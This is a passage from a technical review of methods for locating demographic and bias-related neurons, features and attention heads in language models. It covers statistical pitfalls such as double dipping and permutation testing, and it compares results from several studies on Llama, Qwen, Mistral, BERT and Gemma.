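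Something similar can happen with language models. Qwen misclassified 31 White patients, so if it answered for all 537, it classified 506 correctly. Suppose an intervention changes 10% of its answers at random to one of the other two options. It would correct one or two of the 31 mistakes and make about 51 correct answers wrong. A score based only on the mistakes would show a small improvement, although the model had become much worse. The actual corrections were far more frequent, so random changes don't explain them.

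### New texts from the same dataset

Holding out texts removes the effect of sampling noise, but not the effect of quirks that the whole dataset shares, such as ToxiGen's stereotypes. A neuron that responds to one of these stereotypes will separate the groups as well in the test set as in the training set, but it may not separate them in biographies.

If the exaggeration comes from reusing samples, the effect shrinks on new texts from the same dataset, but if it comes from the dataset's style or topics, the effect persists on new texts from the same dataset and shrinks on text from another source. For example, if a neuron had a d of 0.8 on the probe's training texts, 0.7 on held-out ToxiGen statements and 0.1 on news articles, about 0.1 of the original 0.8 would be due to reusing samples and 0.6 would be specific to ToxiGen.

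Reusing the dataset is probably the more serious of the two problems for ToxiGen, because the sample is fairly large and the texts are very narrow. Both problems could matter for the clinical notes. Testing on new sentences from the same hospital would still confirm the association between White patients and Russia, even if a researcher carefully kept those sentences out of the training set.

The test is also not fully independent if sentences about the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the general error of treating repeated observations of one subject as independent. Lazic found this error in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. For clinical notes, researchers should put all of a patient's notes in the same set.

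### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to divide the texts into three parts. The researcher trains the probe and ranks the neurons on the first, makes every other choice (such as the layers, the group to flip and the factor) on the second, and uses the third only once, for the final measurement. Having fewer texts for that measurement makes it less precise. Mistral made its most common mistake on only 16 patients. Keeping half of them for the final score would leave 8, and a correction rate of 75% would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points instead of 11. Llama's 395 mistakes could easily be split this way.

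Cross-fitting wastes less data than a single split because it uses every text for measurement. The researcher splits the texts in half, selects neurons with the first half and measures them on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Each round measures neurons only on texts that weren't used to select them. However, the two halves may select different neurons, so the average describes the search procedure rather than one fixed list. Little overlap between the two lists would show that the search is unstable.

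A permutation test estimates how much exaggeration the whole procedure produces. Shuffling the labels and comparing cosines checks only the ranking, so the researcher has to carry the shuffled labels through every later step, including the activation measurements. If the selected neurons still differ between the shuffled groups by an average of 0.2 standard deviations, then the procedure produces about that much difference from nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

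p = (1 + number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 20 shuffles does as well as the real labels, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The researcher can store the model's internal states and reuse them for every shuffle, so the model needs to process the texts only once. For clinical notes, the researcher should shuffle labels between patients rather than between sentences.

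The token filter is the hardest step to repeat. With 20 candidates for each of five groups, 100 shuffles would produce 10,000 token lists. A fixed rule makes filtering them feasible. For example, the researcher could write a list of words for each group before looking at any neurons, and keep a neuron only if at least 10 of its top 20 tokens are on the list. Llama's neuron 1186, with eight forms of "native" and eight of "energy", would fail. The rule would also miss neurons whose words the researcher didn't think of, such as surnames or cities.

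Fixing the rule in advance also prevents a less obvious kind of double dipping. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* notes that researchers often alternate for months between looking at their data and running preliminary analyses, until they lose track of which came first. The same can easily happen in a neuron search, because the number of layers, the cutoff, the filter and the flip factor are all easy to change after seeing a result.

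Unlike shuffling the labels, randomizing the model's weights tests whether the trained model has computed anything beyond what was already in the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes for sentiment on each layer of BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. The probes on the real model did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the random copies. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The token embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small language model, explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to 38%, and only the final trained layers were clearly better than the random ones.

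A race probe could have the same problem, since words like "AA" and "Haiti" appear in the input. An accuracy of 90% on direct cues would mean much less if a randomized Llama reached 85%. But comparing against a randomized model can't detect circular selection in the trained one, so it doesn't replace testing with shuffled labels or new texts.

Researchers can also avoid selection by reporting every neuron. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend this in brain imaging, where a map can show all voxels, corrected for the number of tests. For 57,344 neurons, the Bonferroni correction requires a difference of about 4.9 standard errors. That is a d of 0.98 with 50 texts per group, or 0.31 with 500, so a small study would miss most moderately selective neurons. A full map of the neurons would still show how the selected ones compare with all the others, which a list of 20 can't.

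None of these remedies deals with quirks shared across a dataset, so testing for those requires text from another source. Lee and colleagues did this in their toxicity work, training the probe on internet comments and testing interventions on a separate set of prompts. Bashir et al. checked whether the components behind biased outputs stayed the same across datasets and wordings. They also found that removing those components harmed other abilities, such as recognizing names, harm that a test limited to bias would have missed.

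Hu and colleagues could run a cross-dataset test with the data they already have. Because ToxiGen and the clinical notes both cover Asian and Black people, the researchers could select neurons with one dataset and measure them on the other. Unlike the overlap between the two neuron lists, this test would show whether the neurons from ToxiGen also distinguish the groups in clinical notes. The main drawback is that a failure would be hard to interpret. A neuron that responds to toxic statements about Asian people but not to a note about a Mandarin interpreter might be an artifact of ToxiGen, or it might represent only part of what the model associates with the group.

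## What other ways of finding demographic neurons turn up

Hu and colleagues searched only the last four layers, so they could only find neurons there. Studies that rank units in other ways usually cover the whole model, and they disagree about where the relevant units are. *Fairness Pruning* measures how much a neuron's activation changes when one demographic word in a prompt changes. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) compares activations on feminine, masculine and gender-neutral sentences. *The Devil Is in the Neurons* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the model's answer. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2026) selects sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, and *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studies attention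 heads.

| Study | Models | What gets a high score | Where the high scorers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | An output vector close to a probe direction | Last four layers, the only ones searched |
| *Fairness Pruning* | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Salamandra-2B | A large change in activation when a group word changes | Mostly the last layer |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Activation typical of one gender's sentences | Mostly the first six layers |
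| Liu and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa | A large effect on the gap between two groups' probabilities | Last few layers of RoBERTa |
| Shan and Mueller | Gemma-2-9B | An effect on the label, or correlation with a group | 100 features from each layer, by design |
| Robbani | Mistral-7B | Distances between groups that match survey opinions | Attention heads in layers 8 to 28 |

### Activation differences over matched prompts

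*Fairness Pruning* uses pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "The Black neighbor knocked on the door. The resident decided" and the same text with "Asian". It has 70 pairs in English and 100 in Spanish, covering age, gender, race and ethnicity, religion, and physical appearance. A neuron's score for a category is

score = mean over pairs of |mean a_j on prompt 1 − mean a_j on prompt 2|

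where the inner means run over the tokens of each prompt.

The last layer had the highest mean score in all 30 combinations of three models, two languages and five categories. In Llama-3.2-1B, 54% to 80% of the 200 highest-scoring neurons per category were in the last of 16 layers, whereas an even spread would put about 6% there. The range was 79% to 94% in Salamandra-2B, which was trained on a lot of Spanish, and 38% to 69% in Llama-3.2-3B.

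This seems to support searching late layers, as Hu and colleagues did. But the score uses raw activations, which have no common scale across neurons, so the last layer could score highest just because its activations are larger. They plausibly are larger, because the residual stream usually grows as layers add to it, so a late neuron has to add a longer vector than an early one to have the same relative effect. Suppose an early neuron's activation normally varies by 0.05 and changes by 0.05 when "Black" becomes "Asian", while a late neuron's normally varies by 2 and changes by 0.2. The late neuron scores four times as high, even though its change is only a tenth of its normal variation and the early neuron's change is as large as its normal variation.

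The paper's separate scores for the gate and up products, taken before the model multiplies them, fit this explanation. They often peaked in middle layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the top 50 neurons by gate product were spread across 12 or 13 layers, while the top 50 by activation were spread across 6 to 12. Multiplication exaggerates differences in scale between layers. If both products vary three times as much in the last layer as in the middle, the activation varies about nine times as much.

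The lists for different categories also overlap considerably. In Llama-3.2-1B with English prompts, the top 0.1% of neurons for religion and for physical appearance (131 each) have a Jaccard index of 0.32. The index is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The paper takes any value below 0.33 to mean that at least two thirds of each list is unique, but at 0.32 these two lists share 48% of their neurons. Two random lists of this length from the last layer would share about 2%. Some of the shared neurons may respond strongly to almost any change of word.

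Scale can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, the lists would be nearly identical, and more than half of each list differs from every other list. To measure how much scale matters, a researcher could divide each score by the neuron's standard deviation on ordinary text. They could also score pairs with no demographic content, such as "the tired neighbor" and "the hungry neighbor". If the last layer also has the highest mean for these pairs, its lead isn't specific to demographics.

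### What zeroing those neurons did

*Fairness Pruning* then set up to 40 of the highest-scoring neurons to zero and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is that the text doesn't say. Others contain the answer. A positive bias score means that the model's answers lean toward the stereotype, and a negative one means that they lean against it. These are the scores on questions about religion, after zeroing neurons selected for religion:

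| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, answer in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons reduced one kind of bias and increased the other, and zeroing 40 increased both. In the larger model, zeroing 20 removed most of the bias on ambiguous questions and reversed it on the others. The effects on generated text were just as inconsistent. Zeroing five race neurons in Llama-3.2-1B changed what a police officer said to a Black man he was approaching, from saying he would shoot him to saying he would search him. But zeroing the same neurons also produced a story in which a Latino family's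 neighbors "started to hate them", which they hadn't done before.

The paper attributes this to the missing sign. An activation that rises from 1 to 2 gets the same score as one that falls from 2 to 1, so the selected neurons probably include some that strengthen a stereotype and some that weaken it. A neuron that rises in half the pairs and falls in the other half also scores as high as one that always rises. Keeping the sign would help but wouldn't be enough, because a neuron's effect also depends on its output vector, as the contribution formula shows.

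The top neuron for religion in Llama-3.2-1B scored 32% higher than the next one, but zeroing it alone barely changed the results, and five of nine generated texts stayed identical. The paper concludes that the rest of the circuit compensates when the neuron is removed. A simpler possibility is that this neuron has large activations but little influence on the answer.

Chance may also account for some of the changes. The religion scores on ambiguous questions are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests there were 600 questions. The score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers against the stereotype, so the drop from 6.00% to 1.50% could come from as few as 14 changed answers. The paper reports no results for zeroing random neurons from the same layer.

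Zeroing the neurons did little damage to Llama-3.2-1B's other abilities. The model kept an average of 99.49% of its original performance on five general benchmarks. The abstract gives this figure for zeroing at most 40 neurons, but the benchmarks were run only after zeroing 5 or 20.

### Gender neurons in the early layers

You et al. looked for neurons that distinguish feminine, masculine and gender-neutral sentences. Their larger dataset, InclusiveGender, has 8,600 generated sentences per category, each with one gendered or neutral term and at least one matching pronoun. The smaller, GCGender, has 4,176 sentences in total. For each neuron and category, they combined three measures: the standardized difference in mean activation, the difference in the log-odds that the activation is positive, and the difference in means divided by the size of the mean on the other categories. They kept neurons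 that passed fixed thresholds and scored highest for one category.

The selected neurons were mostly early ones, although not in every case:

| Model and dataset | First six layers | Layers 26 and up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, InclusiveGender | 47.3% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GCGender | 41.1% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, InclusiveGender | 78.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GCGender | 90.8% | 4.3% |

"Layers 26 and up" covers six layers in Llama but two in Qwen. On GCGender, Llama's last six layers contain slightly more of the neurons than its first six. On InclusiveGender, Qwen's last two layers contain 10.5% of the neurons, compared with 7% if the neurons were spread evenly across layers.

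An early peak makes sense for these sentences, because a neuron in the first layers can detect "she" or "policewoman" almost directly from the token, and these words distinguish the three categories. But *Fairness Pruning* also changed a single explicit word and recorded the same kind of activation, and it found the strongest response near the end of the model. The most obvious difference is scale, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the advantage that late neurons get from their larger activations. The third measure may even favor early neurons, because it becomes very large when a neuron's mean on the other categories is close to zero. The models and categories differ too, and gender was the least concentrated category in the Llama models that *Fairness Pruning* tested.

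You et al. also applied two older selection methods to the same models and sentences. LAPE picks neurons whose chance of being active is concentrated in one category. sNeuron-TST picks the neurons with the highest activations for each category and removes any picked for more than one. For Qwen on GCGender, LAPE found 32% of its neurons in the first six layers and 42% in layers 16 to 25, where the new method found only 2%. The choice of score alone can therefore shift where gender appears to be located by half the model.

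(The layer figures for sNeuron-TST look wrong. It takes the same number of neurons from every layer, so Llama's first six layers should hold 19% of them, but the table gives 33%.)

You and colleagues tested their neurons by switching off those for two gender categories and asking the models to rewrite sentences in the third. The effects on word choice were small. When the target was feminine, feminine words rose from 7.98% to 8.15% of Qwen's output on InclusiveGender, and from 7.55% to 8.44% of Llama's. When the target was masculine, feminine words also rose in Llama's output, from 0.89% to 1.54%, even though its feminine neurons were off. The paper lists this increase as a decrease of 0.65 points, apparently because of a sign error.

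The older methods changed the percentages more, often in the wrong direction, which You and colleagues count against them. Part of that change comes from longer answers. With sNeuron-TST, the share of feminine words in Qwen's feminine rewrites fell by 3.8 percentage points, but the number per response rose from 2.10 to 2.27. The responses had roughly doubled in length, from about 26 words to 54.

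Human judgments are more favorable to the new method. Two annotators, who didn't know which outputs came from the altered model, found the right gender in about 97% of its rewrites and 86% of the originals. However, the effect on word choice depends heavily on the thresholds. Raising the minimum rate of positive activation from 0.08 to 0.10 turned a gain of 0.07 points in feminine words into a loss of 0.10. The figures for the chosen thresholds are identical to the main test results, which suggests that the thresholds were chosen and evaluated on the same data.

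### Estimating a neuron's effect with gradients

Gradient attribution tries to measure directly how much a neuron influences the model's answer. Liu and colleagues' version, called integrated gap gradients or IG², starts from sentences such as "The Gender of this lonely person is [MASK]", in which BERT or RoBERTa has to fill in the missing word. Let G be the absolute difference between the probabilities of two answers, such as "female" and "male". The score of neuron j is

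IG²_j = a_j × ∫₀¹ G′(α · a_j) dα

where G′ is the slope of G as the neuron's activation changes. In practice, the method raises the activation from near zero to its normal value in 20 steps, calculates the slope at each step, averages the slopes, and multiplies by the activation.

If only neuron j changes along the integration path, IG²_j equals the gap with the neuron at its normal activation minus the gap with it at zero. Suppose the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and zeroing the neuron makes them 0.7 and 0.2. The gap falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the score is 0.3. A neuron that narrows the gap gets a negative score. IG² therefore keeps the sign that *Fairness Pruning* discards. It also takes account of everything that later layers do with the neuron's output, which cosine similarity can't. Using gradients saves computation, because one backward pass through the network gives a slope for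 every neuron, while measuring the effect of zeroing each one takes a separate run.

Liu and colleagues tested the neurons they found in FairBERTa, a RoBERTa model that other researchers had trained on text rewritten to counter stereotypes. For women and men described with negative adjectives, zeroing the neurons reduced the gap by 23%, and doubling their activations increased it by 29%. Changing the same number of random neurons had little effect. This result is much clearer than the one from *Fairness Pruning*, but it partly follows from how the neurons were chosen, since a high score means that zeroing the neuron should reduce the gap. The test mainly confirms that the approximation works and that the effects of several neurons add up.

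In RoBERTa, most of these neurons were in the last few layers. In FairBERTa, about as many neurons passed the cutoff, but a substantial number were in the first few layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the retraining reduced bias through this shift, since early neurons are further from the output. That doesn't follow from the scores, which already include each neuron's effect on the answer, whatever layer it is in.

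The neurons may also not be specific to prejudice. A neuron that makes "female" more likely in every sentence of this form will widen or narrow the gap whether the adjective is judgmental, like "lonely" or "brave", or neutral, like "tall". Subtracting the neuron's score on sentences without a judgmental adjective would isolate the adjective's contribution.

### Attribution and correlation on the same features

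Shan and Mueller compared two ways of selecting units in Gemma-2-9B. Their units are features of sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, and these features should be less polysemantic than neurons. The model had to assign a race or gender to names and to 41 professions, though only the names have a right answer. It also had to assign education levels to the professions.

Their attribution method uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature raises the log-probability of the label the model gives. Their correlation method looks for features whose activation goes up or down with a particular label. They set the top 100 features per layer from each method to zero, then measured the KL divergence between the distribution of labels for professions and a reference distribution. KL divergence is 0 for a perfect match and has no upper limit. The reference was an equal share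 for each race or gender, and US labor statistics for education.

| Task used to select the features | Bias measured | Before | Attribution features zeroed | Correlation features zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Race of professions | 0.910 | 0.599 | 1.125 |
| Gender of names | Gender of professions | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.656 |
| Education of professions | Education of professions | 1.692 | 2.969 | 1.172 |

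Attribution worked best for race and slightly better for gender, while correlation worked best for education. The model still recognized names well after the attribution features were zeroed, with accuracy falling from 94.9% to 92.9% for race and rising from 87.3% to 88.0% for gender. For education, zeroing the attribution features made the model answer "Bachelor" for nearly everything, including every teacher. Zeroing the race features that both methods selected nearly doubled racial bias, to 1.784.

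Unlike IG², the attribution score measures a feature's effect on the label the model gives, not on the gap between that label and the alternatives, so a feature that helps the model produce any label in the required format will score high. The prompts asked for lines in a fixed format, such as "engineer - Asian", and the top attribution features responded to numbers, programming syntax and technical terms. Shan and Mueller interpret these features as signs of formal language that the model associates with particular groups, but they could equally be features for writing structured lists. Zeroing attribution features raised the perplexity of the output by 30% on average, compared with 4% for correlation features, which is consistent with the second explanation.

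Attribution's advantage for race also depended on word order. When the label came before the profession, zeroing the selected features increased racial bias with every method. In a separate test with ordinary sentences about people in various jobs, the choice of method made almost no difference. The unaltered model was right on 69.6% of the 240 sentences in which the pronoun goes against the stereotype for the job. Zeroing features raised this to 79.6% with attribution and 78.6% with correlation, a difference of two or three sentences.

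### Attention heads

All the methods for neurons leave out attention, which also writes to the residual stream. Robbani's study of Mistral-7B suggests that this omission matters. He gave the model descriptions of 169 groups defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and recorded its internal state at the last token. He checked whether groups with similar answers in Pew surveys of Americans also had similar internal states, using the rank correlation between the distances between groups in the survey and those in the model.

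The best of the 1,024 attention heads gave a higher correlation than the best layer of the residual stream for all six pairs of attributes. For religion and political party, the correlation was 0.60 for the best head and 0.26 for the best layer. When Robbani selected the head on one half of the groups and tested it on the other, the correlation was still about 0.5. The outputs of the MLP layers gave results more like the residual stream's than the heads'. A probe on the residual stream can therefore miss group structure that is clear in one head, because the contributions of all the other components dilute it.

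These correlations measure only how well a head's arrangement of groups matches their opinions. A head could separate every group perfectly and still arrange them in a way unrelated to those opinions. The match was weakest for groups defined by race and religion, where the correlation was only 0.21 to 0.32 after correcting for selection.

Robbani then replaced the output of all 32 heads in one layer with the output for a different group. This affected the model's survey answers most clearly for race and political ideology, whose internal arrangement was among the less faithful. The pairs with the most faithful arrangements, such as age and party, showed no effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Even replacing the group's description in the prompt moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their total error, so there was little influence to find.

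### Writing a word, responding to a cue, causing an answer

Some of the disagreement about location comes from different ideas of what a demographic neuron is. For example, when Llama has to name the race of a patient who needed a Mandarin interpreter, cosine similarity with a final-layer probe tends to find a late neuron that promotes the output "Asian", while comparing activations on different texts can find an early one that responds to "Mandarin". If the model also answers "Asian" for a patient with a Russian interpreter, the cause may be a neuron that responds to "interpreter". Gradient attribution could find this neuron even though it looks unrelated to race by the other two methods.

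This explains how both studies could be right, though Hu and colleagues found race neurons in late layers and You and colleagues found gender neurons mostly in early ones. It doesn't explain why the results of You and colleagues conflict with those of *Fairness Pruning*, since both measure responses to words in the text. Differences in scale, model and category are more likely reasons.

Hu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both point to late layers, but they may agree because of the task. When the answer is a group word, a late neuron that writes the word affects the answer directly. If the model had to recommend a job or a treatment, the neurons that write "Asian" might have no effect on the answer, and a search for the neurons that cause bias could lead to a different part of the model.

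None of these studies ranked the same model's demographic neurons both by cosine similarity to a probe and by another method. The closest comparison is in Yang and colleagues' work on toxicity, where choosing neurons by cosine similarity or by small activations gave similar results. For race, the comparison would be easy to run because the studies by Hu and colleagues and by You and colleagues both used Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher could use one set of clinical notes to score all 458,752 neurons by cosine similarity to the probe, by standardized activation difference, and by effect on the gap between two race labels. Any neuron near the top of all three rankings would be worth studying.
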